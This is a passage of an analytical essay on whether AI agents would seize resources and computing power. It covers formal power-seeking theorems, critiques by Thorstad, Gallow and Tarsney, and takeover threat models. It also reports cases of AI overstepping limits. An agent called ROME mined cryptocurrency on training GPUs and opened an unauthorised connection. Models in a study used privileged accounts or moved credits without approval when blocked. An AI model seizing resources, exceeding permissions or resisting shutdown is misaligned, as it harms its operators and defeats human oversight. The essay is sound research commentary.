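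The theorems are weaker than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that, under very general assumptions, rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". A single non-null action, such as putting one solar panel in a desert, is enough to satisfy them. Theorem 3 also gives a condition under which the agent cares too little about a region to leave it alone, but it does not give one under which the agent cares enough to do so.

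### The Bit Universe

The argument that the agent takes nearly everything, rather than just something, relies on a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible at the end, and a 1 may be worth more in some regions than in others.

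The following eight-bit example uses the paper's rules but does not appear in it. Region A has four bits set to 0, each worth 1 to the agent if it becomes a 1. Region H, where the humans live, has four bits set to 1, each worth w. The agent starts with no energy and has plenty of time.

| Plan | A at the end | H at the end | Total | If w = 0 | If w = 0.3 | If w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
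| Leave H alone | XX11 | 1111 | 2 + 4w | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Burn half of H | X111 | XX11 | 3 + 2w | 3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Burn all of H | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn two bits of A to flip the other two. If it burns all of H, it can flip all four bits of A. It therefore spares H only if 2 + 4w is more than 4, which means w is above one half. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, with u = 2, U(b) = 4 and Δu = 4w.

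An agent with w = 0 is indifferent to H and burns it for fuel, without any hostility toward the people there. An agent with w = 0.3 cares about H and would never damage it without a reason, but it also burns every bit, because burning two bits of H produces one more 1 in A. An agent with w = 0.8 cares enough about H to leave it alone.

That last agent is safe partly by luck, because H was already in the state the agent likes best. Suppose instead that the people of H want the pattern 1010 and H starts that way. If w is below one half, the agent burns everything. If w is between one half and 1, it keeps the 1s and burns the 0s for fuel. If w is above 1, it burns three bits of A and uses some of the energy to turn H into 1111. The pattern does not survive at any value of w. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that an optimal plan in the Bit Universe leaves at most one 0 in any region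 the agent cares about. Giving people's region a high weight therefore does not protect them unless the agent also values what they value.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to prevent this. Designers could avoid building powerful agents that maximise anything, which is the aim of satisficing and quantilisation, or they could find a goal that gives the agent the right incentives for how it treats the places where people live.

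### Trade instead of seizure

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*, Hall expects intelligent machines to trade with people. The argument rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Hall's example, a skilled worker makes eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and a neighbour, Joe, makes one of either. In an eight-hour day the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, then they swap 12 widgets for the eight doohickeys. Compared with making the same goods alone, the skilled worker saves half an hour and Joe saves four hours. Hall concludes that AIs will still gain from trading with people even if the AIs become much more productive.

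Waser similarly argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical, because cooperation and trade are useful for so many goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade as long as trade is the easiest way to get resources out of a region. They consider it reasonable to assume that this holds for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But a machine that could gain far more by rearranging the region would do so if nobody could stop it.

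Hall's example can be extended by making the skilled worker a machine and giving Joe's workshop room for a second machine just as good. Trading with Joe saves half an hour of machine work a day, but replacing him adds eight hours. Joe is safe only if evicting him and running the second machine would use up the equivalent of more than seven and a half hours of work a day. The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the argument from comparative advantage tacitly assumes trading partners own themselves. In the classic model, a country that refuses to trade lives off its own production. If its neighbour conquers it instead, its fate depends on what the conqueror wants.

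Hall also cites World Bank figures from 2006, in which natural resources made up only about 2% of wealth per person in rich countries, while skills, institutions and other intangibles made up about 80%. An invader who wanted that wealth would destroy most of it by driving out the people. This should protect people as long as machines need human skills and institutions, but it gives little protection once machines can do everything better. Hall accepts that AIs might differ in ability much more than humans do, which could remove the pressure to cooperate. He also grants that any two agents with different goals will each prefer to control a resource that both could use, which is close to the starting assumption of the model he is supposed to refute.

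### More energy elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler expects no conflict over resources, because AIs could live anywhere, while humans can live only in the thin shell of oxygen around Earth. He predicts in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that the machines "will leave the Earth, and never look back".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that Earth's resources would still have value to the agent even if there were better sources elsewhere. By their estimate, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other organisms on an average square metre hold roughly another 100 million joules of chemical energy. Burning those organisms would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, but only once. The agent would leave this energy alone only if collecting it, on top of everything the agent takes from space, used up more than it brought in.

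The same result holds in the Bit Universe. If region A has a million bits at 0 instead of four, the agent gets 500,000 + 4w for leaving H alone and 500,002 for burning it, so it still spares H only if w is above one half. Its wealth doesn't change its choice because it still has 0s that it would like to flip.

The result is different if the agent can run out of uses for energy. Suppose the example with the four-bit region A also had a third region, with four bits that the agent doesn't care about. The agent could burn those bits to set all of A to 1, and would then need no more energy. H would survive for any w above zero. Tipler's argument therefore works only if the agent's wants are limited and the universe is large, and the agent that kept checking its 32 paperclips shows how hard it may be to limit an agent's wants.

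Yudkowsky argued more bluntly against optimism like Tipler's in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. The fact that Arnault could easily afford it is no reason to expect him to pay.

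The same figure is also a reason for hope, because an agent that valued Earth's survival at only a billionth of everything else it could achieve would leave the gap. In the million-bit universe, H is likewise safe once its four bits together are worth more than 2 out of 500,000. A machine in a large universe still has to care about people, but it can care much less, provided that it cares about the right thing. Yudkowsky agrees that keeping people alive would take few resources. At 100 watts per person, all human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he does not believe that developers know how to make a machine want to provide that power.

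### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts the proofs but disputes what people infer from them. He distinguishes the claim that power would help agents with many different goals, the claim that those agents would pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

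On this view, the results about indifferent agents are true but unsurprising. Thorstad, for example, does not care about coffee beans and grinds them every morning. A general warning about AI must also cover machines that care about people, and only Theorem 3 is relevant to those. But Theorem 3 concerns trade-offs, and moving resources from one place to another is often proper, as when a government taxes a rich province to build a hospital in a poor one. The warning would still need proof that a superintelligence would make trade-offs bad enough to disempower humanity.

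Moral philosophers and decision theorists have spent decades working on ways to block extreme trade-offs. Thorstad lists absolute prohibitions, extra weight for whoever is worst off, aversion to risk, and a ceiling on utility. In the eight-bit example, if the value of A were capped at 2, the agent would gain nothing by burning H and would spare it for any w above zero. Thorstad asks why a machine clever enough to overpower humanity should have preferences too crude to include any of these, and calls this the "wise fool" problem.

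The ceiling works so well here partly because the agent knows the outcome of everything it does. Unlike the agent with the 32 paperclips, it never wants to make success more certain. Because the model leaves out uncertainty, it is not evidence for or against the remedy.

Thorstad also points out that somebody has to choose w. Nothing in the paper shows that designers would give the human region a low weight, and if they gave it a high one, the agent would move resources into H. This is a good objection to the version in which H starts as 1111, but not to the one in which people wanted 1010, because there a high weight makes the agent overwrite their pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky, say that human preferences are complicated and independent of the machine's. Thorstad objects that their theorems do not clearly support this and that they do not argue for it in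 enough detail. He adds that AI systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments. Whether a superintelligence would act on such judgments is a separate question, but he wants an argument from anyone who assumes it would not.

In one remedy Thorstad suggests, the agent estimates the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiplies the action's utility by γ. If γ is 0.1 for burning H and 1 for leaving it alone, then for the indifferent agent in the eight-bit example, the utility of burning H falls from 4 to 0.4 while the utility of leaving it alone stays at 2, so the agent leaves H alone. The agent would still burn H if doing so brought more than ten times as much utility as leaving it alone. Thorstad also mentions stronger versions, which multiply by γ² or discard every action whose γ is too low. All these versions depend on good estimates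 of γ, and an agent that searches very hard for high scores will tend to find plans whose danger it has underestimated.

How much people need the agent to care about them also depends on small details of the rules. In Thorstad's restatement of the Bit Universe, the agent can burn only 1s, and utility adds up over time. The agent would then get no fuel from the 0s in region A, and over a long period the threshold for w would be close to 1 instead of one half. His criticisms do not depend on this difference, but nobody knows which version of the rules better represents real land and energy.

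Thorstad raises similar objections to Turner and colleagues' later theorems about keeping options open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyses the claim in a more abstract framework and concludes that it is at least partly true but may be of limited help in predicting what agents will do.

### What the model takes for granted

A seizure that meets resistance uses up resources, unlike a cheap lunch. MIRI's summary of the paper includes the condition that the resources must be worth more to the agent than those used up in extracting them. In the eight-bit example, suppose the people of H force the agent to use up one unit of energy before it can burn their first bit. The agent has to burn a bit of A to get that unit. Its best raid then yields 3 + w, so it leaves H alone if w is above one third. If the defence forces it to use up two units, a raid gains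 nothing, and H is safe from any agent that cares about it at all. Good defences can therefore protect a place that the agent cares little about. The model also leaves out the risk of failure or punishment, which might deter a real agent.

The model doesn't really account for rivals, because the agent treats everyone else as a predictable part of some region. Rivals who might retaliate could make the agent more careful or more ruthless. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a massive industrial race among AIs that cannot coordinate, in which any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by keeping humans alive. An AI that cared about humans only a billionth as much as everything else would not give up that much to save them.

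The agent values only the final state of each region and adds those values up, which excludes some ordinary motives. For example, it has no reason to prefer a plan without theft or broken promises to one with them if both end in the same state. Separating the regions also makes the model too optimistic, because actions in A can affect H only through the agent's stock of resources. A real factory can poison a neighbouring river without its owner taking anything from the neighbours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries.

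The assumption of a perfect maximiser matters most for a drive towards computing power, because an agent that already knows the best plan does not need computers to look for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could only add computing power by hand, for example by letting the agent act once every hundred steps until it obtains a certain resource, and they call such fixes somewhat ad hoc. They hope that a model of agents with limited reasoning would reveal a general incentive to acquire computing power, and they accept that their own model cannot show when such an agent would start taking resources. Their paper mentions Minsky's machine as an illustration of the problem, but that machine would acquire computers to search for a proof it has not yet found, so the theorems do not cover its reason for acquiring them.

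## Whether the usefulness of computing power means that AI systems would seize it

Critics of Minsky's story mostly accept that more computers would help the machine find its proof, but doubt that it would therefore seize the computers. People often forgo useful things because getting them would harm someone or be too much trouble.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) names the three claims distinguished in his earlier paper on power-seeking theorems. The table applies these claims to computing power.

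| Thorstad's name for the claim | What it means for computing power | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | More compute would raise the chance of success for many different goals | |
| Goal Pursuit | Many different AI agents would be likely to try to get more compute | Agents have several goals at once, and getting compute has a price |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would go so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Agents might stop at a modest amount, or refuse to harm anyone for it |

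As Thorstad's example of the bank robbery illustrates, people can find money useful without being willing to steal it. Some people do rob banks, but very few want permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point about costs. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow argues that we can't assume such costs would be low even for a superintelligence, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and so depends on the agent's desires. A machine that most wants to spend its time calculating digits of pi loses some of that time if it stops to fight humanity. This argument works for a machine that doesn't want to be interrupted, but not for one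 that wants as many digits as possible, because that machine may get more of them by building computers first.

Thorstad's main target is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that can plan.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
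4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. If power helps with almost any goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to seek it. Carlsmith, quoted by Tarsney, writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so an agent that already pursues a problematic objective will generally have reason to gain power, other things being equal. Thorstad objects that other things often aren't equal. Two other defences of the argument, one by Leonard Dung and one by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, define instrumental convergence only as the claim that certain goals are useful for many others. On Thorstad's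 reading, they still need a separate argument for what agents would do.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to supply that argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle whether fears of power-seeking machines simply project human traits onto software, as Pinker and several AI researchers had suggested. Their agents have no psychology. A reward function gives each state a number, and an agent moves between states by following a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

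A small decision tree illustrates the main result. Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or stay on and settle permanently into job A, B or C. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four possible endings. In six of them, being switched off gets the 3, so the agent allows it. In the other 18, one of the jobs gets the 3, so the agent stays on.

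In Turner and colleagues' claim that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, "most" refers to a count of rearrangements. They take any reward function and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. If one branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. The count covers mathematical possibilities and does not measure how often developers build agents that favour either branch.

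Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They calculate it by taking the best result an agent could get under each of many reward functions and averaging those results, leaving out the reward of the agent's present state, which it can no longer influence. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, an agent that is permanently shut off has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose among three permanent jobs has 3/4, and one with 99 jobs to choose from has 0.99. Each added option raises the average, but by less than the one before.

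A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the requirement that agents choose perfectly, which answers the objection that no real system is a perfect maximiser. It covers any decision procedure that depends on the expected utility of outcomes and that someone could direct at different outcomes by changing a setting. The conclusion is still based on counting how many of the possible settings lead to power-seeking.

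### Thorstad's case against the count

Turner and colleagues proved theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They conjecture, but did not prove, that a very patient agent would also gather resources at other agents' expense. This conjecture matters most for a drive towards computing power, and Thorstad sees no easy way to derive it from the theorems. An agent that keeps its options open might keep people around, because they make more kinds of interaction possible. Seeking power in the technical sense is also compatible with harmless goals. An agent that wants to save whales or drink green tea seeks power if it puts itself in a better position to do so.

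Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move around inside Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states where the agent can remain, the small tree above now has 12 possible endings, and the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in three quarters of the rearrangements. Under the counting argument used earlier to show that the agent would resist shutdown, most agents would therefore choose it.

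If that conclusion is right, developers have an easy fix. If it is wrong, presumably because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can infer little from the number of states about what agents want, and the original argument loses its force as well. The result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. The same problem affects computing power. A bigger data centre opens a vast number of new states if every possible calculation counts separately, but very few if only the finished proof counts.

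Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. Suppose that someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, this person would value one of the crimes most. Nobody would conclude that a kind passer-by avoids crime only by luck. The passer-by's values came from upbringing and moral learning. Adding another crime to the list would raise the share of rearrangements that favour crime, but it wouldn't make those values more fragile.

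This is the most damaging of the three objections, but its strength depends on how closely training an AI system resembles raising a child, which is an empirical question. The count would be a fair guide if training left a system's goals close to random, but irrelevant if training reliably gave systems decent values. Turner and colleagues' model does not include training, so it provides no evidence about which is the case.

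### Agents with random desires

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, the defenders' assumption that Thorstad rejects, and asks what would follow if a superintelligence's desires were random. The agent, called Sia, assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. These numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to be above that average as below it. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

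For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This holds even if one of them is seizing all the computers on Earth. With three available acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and with four at least 12.5%. Random desires do make some choices more likely than others, however, and Gallow finds three such biases:

- Sia somewhat favours acts that leave less to chance.
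- Sia tends to keep the desires it already has.
- Sia favours choices that lead to more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources. A game of Russian roulette shows how the bias towards later choices differs from a desire to survive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger, because only one plan takes the safe option immediately and all the others start with pulling the trigger.

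A reader objected that the decisions Gallow analyzed include nothing like gaining technology or resources, and proposed a simulated world with a million time steps. Agents could gather resources in the early steps and use them to reshape the world in later ones. The reader expected most random agents to gather first. Gallow replied that more plans begin with gathering, which would bias agents toward it, but that each of those plans leaves more to chance, which would bias agents against it. Gallow thought it was difficult to say which bias would be stronger.

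Whether an AI seeks computing power could depend heavily on how predictable the results of its actions are. Suppose an AI called Sia can do one of three jobs now, or get more computers and then do one of nine other jobs. If every result is certain, the best of the 12 plans begins with getting computers 75% of the time. Now suppose each of the nine later jobs could end in a huge number of ways. Their good and bad possibilities average out, so all nine look about average. Sia then gets the computers only if all three immediate jobs are worse than average, which happens about one time in eight.

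Computing power may be a special case because an agent with more of it can better predict the results of its plans, which reduces uncertainty. But Gallow suspects that Sia would add uncertainty by improving its own thinking, since it can't know in advance what a cleverer Sia would choose. As another reader pointed out, the assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an agent that wants a proof by three o'clock will usually be fairly happy to have it by four.

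*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to get around Gallow's result by deriving an agent's incentive to avoid human override from the need to persist, without assuming any distribution of goals. It concedes that an argument that gives the direction of an incentive but not its size is not a prediction.

### When more power is better for every goal

Tarsney looks for the part of the thesis that survives these criticisms. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. The agent's utilities are random, but the assumptions about them are weaker than Gallow's: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

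Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With its present computers, an agent can give each any probability between 20% and 60%, provided that the three add up to 100%. With more computers, the range widens to between 10% and 80%, so the agent can make whichever outcome it likes best more likely. Tarsney proves that in a case like this, where the range expands in every direction, the agent will choose the extra power with probability 1. He gives compute, money and energy as examples of all-purpose resources that might have this effect, though he adds that the description is idealised.

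If the range expands in only some directions, the agent is more likely to choose the extra power but not certain to, because the new possibilities may not include anything it wants. Many choices are harder still to compare. Suppose there are four outcomes, and the agent can have one of two abilities:

| | Value to an agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally | Value to an agent that wants one outcome and cares about no other |
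|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers being able to rule something out, while the one that is hard to please prefers being able to bring something about. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals therefore can't always tell which option the agent would regard as giving it more power.

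The thesis is much more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power serves nearly any goal better than nearly anything else, so an agent may take large risks to get it. If its best ordinary plan has a 60% chance of success and a takeover would make success certain, it should attempt the takeover as long as the risk of ending up with nothing is below 40%. If the ordinary plan works 99% of the time, it should attempt the takeover only if that risk is below 1%. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little in a world with many strong rivals, where no agent can hope for near-absolute power.

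Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a related but more limited result. If an agent keeps all its old options and gives up nothing to get new ones, and nothing else changes, the new options can never lower the best expected value it can reach. For example, an agent whose best option is worth 7 moves up to 9 if it gains an option worth 9, and stays at 7 if it gains one worth 3. But if getting the new options takes time or provokes a response, and this subtracts 3 from the value of every option, the best option is worth only 6. The agent would have done better to keep its original options, the best of which was worth 7.

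Computers are never quite free, since even stealing them takes time and may alarm their owners. Gallow mocks results that ignore these drawbacks, remarking that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful when they are free. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because compute that is almost free is much more useful than candles for most goals a machine might have. The dispute then depends on how close to free a very capable agent could make compute.

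### Would trained systems be single-minded?

All these models include an agent with fixed preferences but not the process that produced them. Defenders of the fourth step in Carlsmith's argument therefore usually start from misalignment. Mild misalignment is easy to find, and Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that the amount it could get would outweigh that harm.

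Training has produced some strange goals. Developers rewarded one agent when few tomato plants looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue but points out that these systems were very simple, while a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is pointless.

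To illustrate, Thorstad used an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this one aim. The model listed sensible strategies. When asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused, on the grounds that the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives and prevent suffering.

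The usual reply is that a system can understand people's wishes without sharing them, as a con artist understands a victim's. This reply rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. As Tarsney puts it, skill at working out means to ends does not guarantee that a system cares about human welfare or dislikes power. A system that had learned only to write answers people approve of would have refused in much the same words as GPT-4o.

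That reply defeats any inference from understanding alone, but a weaker form of Thorstad's point still holds. Minsky's machine went wrong because its instructions mentioned only a proof. A system that knows what its users leave unsaid can at least represent the goal they had in mind, so developers can try to train it to pursue that goal instead of a crude formula. Whether the training succeeds is a separate question, and the conversation with GPT-4o is very weak evidence about it, because describing what one would do as a superintelligence involves no temptation.

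Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised another objection to the classic argument that AI would seek power in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the argument tacitly assumes that AI models pursue one narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found them to be much more complicated. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

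*On the adolescence of technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that people have argued carefully for this conclusion, and that a complicated set of goals would not help. If an agent's goals approach their limits at different speeds, nearly everything in the universe will go to the goal that is slowest to be satisfied.

Suppose, for example, that an agent divides a million units of resources between two goals. Spending x units on the first is worth 1 − e^(−x), and spending y units on the second is worth 1 − 1/(1 + y). Both values approach 1, but the first does so much faster. The division with the highest total value gives about 28 units to the first goal and the remaining 999,972 to the second, so the agent would appear to care only about the second.

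But those 28 units are enough to bring the first goal within about a trillionth of complete success. If that goal is for people to live well, they do about as well as the agent can make them, even though nearly everything else goes into computers. So the response is right about where the resources would go, but we can infer less from it than it seems about whether anyone would be harmed. That depends on whether the quickly satisfied goal is the right one. An agent with a slightly distorted idea of a good human life would carry out the distorted version almost perfectly.

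Nobody seems to have replied directly to Thorstad's 2026 paper yet, but philosophers on the other side have defended the general argument. Replying to critics of their own work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give three reasons to doubt that alignment will save humanity: AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours, instrumental convergence suggests that they will seek power and self-preservation, and alignment techniques have an uninspiring record. Convergence is only part of their case, which also depends on what goals AI systems acquire. Goldstein also co-wrote the work that Thorstad cites on how well language models understand morality. The two positions are compatible, because language models may be safer than the machines people imagined earlier and still not be safe enough.

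Tarsney grants that some agents may dislike seeking power in itself, as Thorstad dislikes robbery, and that a strong enough dislike could override any incentive. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences, Tarsney argues, should think it just as likely to like seeking power. On that assumption, the overall tendency towards power may remain, and even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence has it would be alarming. Thorstad would presumably answer that developers know more than that, since they choose the training.

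### What each side would have to show about computing power

Anyone who predicts that an AI system would seize computing power needs to explain why it would not rent it instead. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal with the computers it has, 75% with rented ones and 80% with stolen ones. If a failed theft would reduce that chance to zero and renting costs the agent nothing it cares about, stealing makes sense only when the risk of failure is below about 6%. Without the option to rent, the agent would accept a risk of up to 25%. A cheap and legal supply of computing power therefore removes much of the reason to steal, unless the agent wants far more than anyone would sell it or has a use for it that suppliers would forbid.

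Anyone who argues that AI systems would seize computing power also has to explain how much they would take. An agent might take one unused server and have no reason to take a second. It would go on to convert the whole planet into computing hardware only if, at every scale along the way, the benefit of more computing power outweighed the effort, resources and danger involved in getting it. A very large task or an endless search for certainty could keep the benefit positive, but proponents would have to show that trained systems acquire goals like these and that none of the systems' other values would stop them.

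Sceptics have to show that AI systems would hold back even when computing power is easy to take. Bank robbery suits their argument because almost everyone recognises it as wrong. Taking computing power can look much more innocent, as when a program starts a few extra processes on an idle machine or keeps a server running after its task is over. There is far less human writing about such acts than about theft and murder, so a system could absorb ordinary morality thoroughly and still have no clear standard for how many processors it may use.

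They would also need some assurance that unusual systems would not try to seize computing power. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63%. Copies of the same model are not independent, so the actual chance could be lower or higher. One attempt would be far from a catastrophe if other systems and people could stop it, so the danger depends heavily on how close any single agent could come to absolute power.

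Researchers can already study parts of this disagreement by testing whether systems take processors that nobody gave them and whether they stop once they have enough for the task. But researchers can run these tests only where a system could succeed in taking processors without causing harm, and Tarsney's analysis suggests that the incentive to take them is strongest where success would be harmful.

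## What AI systems have done with computing power within their reach

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME when the agent, without being asked, began using some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means carrying out long calculations in return for digital coins. *Let It Flow*, the team's technical report on the model, first posted in December 2025, describes the incident. ROME is a language model that writes and runs code, and it did the mining during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

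Early one morning, the firewall on Alibaba's cloud servers sent a burst of alerts. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and there were also attempts to reach the internal network. Engineers suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals. When the engineers compared the times with their training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the AI agent they were training was running code. In one episode, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

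The team mentions lost training capacity, higher costs and legal exposure, but does not say how many processors the agent used, for how long, or whether it earned any coins. The team later reviewed all its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, disregard for limits people had set, and behaviour people could not trust or check. It then built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut. For later training, it produced examples of agents doing such tasks safely.

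*Let It Flow* calls the episodes "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret, because "instrumental" suggests a goal and a side effect need not serve one. The team names no goal that the mining served and writes that the tasks did not require it. Mining took processors away from the agent's own training, so it would be an odd way to get more computing power for its tasks, which is the motive some press reports gave. An agent might plan to rent more machines with the coins, but the team describes no such plan. ROME may simply have imitated writing about servers, in which hacked machines are typically used for mining. The case is good evidence that a trained agent can misuse processors without being told to, but it does little to show that agents want to accumulate them.

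### Shortcuts when the official route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, changing the circumstances one at a time to find out what prompts the behaviour, which a single incident can't show. Every task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to submit a training job for graphics processors before a deadline, and could do so under a more privileged account that isn't its own. In another, a team is running out of cloud credits, and the agent could move some from a different team without the finance department's approval. The instructions never suggest the shortcut. The agent comes across it in the files and tools on a simulated computer, and a program checks what the agent did.

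Each model attempted each task three times under eight conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. That figure mixes very different situations, including some in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The totals and differences in the paper imply the following breakdown:

| Situation | Runs | Shortcuts taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 840 | 17 | 2.0% |
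| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 210 | 37 | 17.6% |
| Rules vague | 210 | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 210 | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 210 | 1 | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the models took the shortcut as a means to an end, because they almost never took it when it didn't help. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference to how often it took the shortcut, but blocking the official route raised the rate about ninefold. A review of the logs confirmed that agents took the shortcut for the sake of the task in 83 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first.

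When the official route was blocked and the cloud budget was 500 credits short, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took only what it needed, transferring exactly 500 credits from the other team. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The task with the graphics processors produced at most 13 of the 86 cases in its 240 runs, since three other tasks accounted for 73.

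Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models combined. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. But each model had only 168 runs, and zero cases in 168 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. At that rate, a company running a million such tasks a day would see about 18,000 shortcuts.

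Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept their tasks mundane to try to rule out role-play, a common weakness of earlier tests, in which a model may misbehave because the story seems to call for it. They found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly recognised that it might be in a test, although a model could suspect this without writing it down. Wording still mattered. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and a blocked route, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the rules cut this to 4 of 18, as did an approved way of reporting that they were stuck. If the models had a strong drive to get resources, such mild interventions should not have worked so well.

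### What models write about instrumental goals

Other researchers give a model a written scenario and have a second model grade the answer. Yufei He and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about evading shutdown, breaking into computers, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people.

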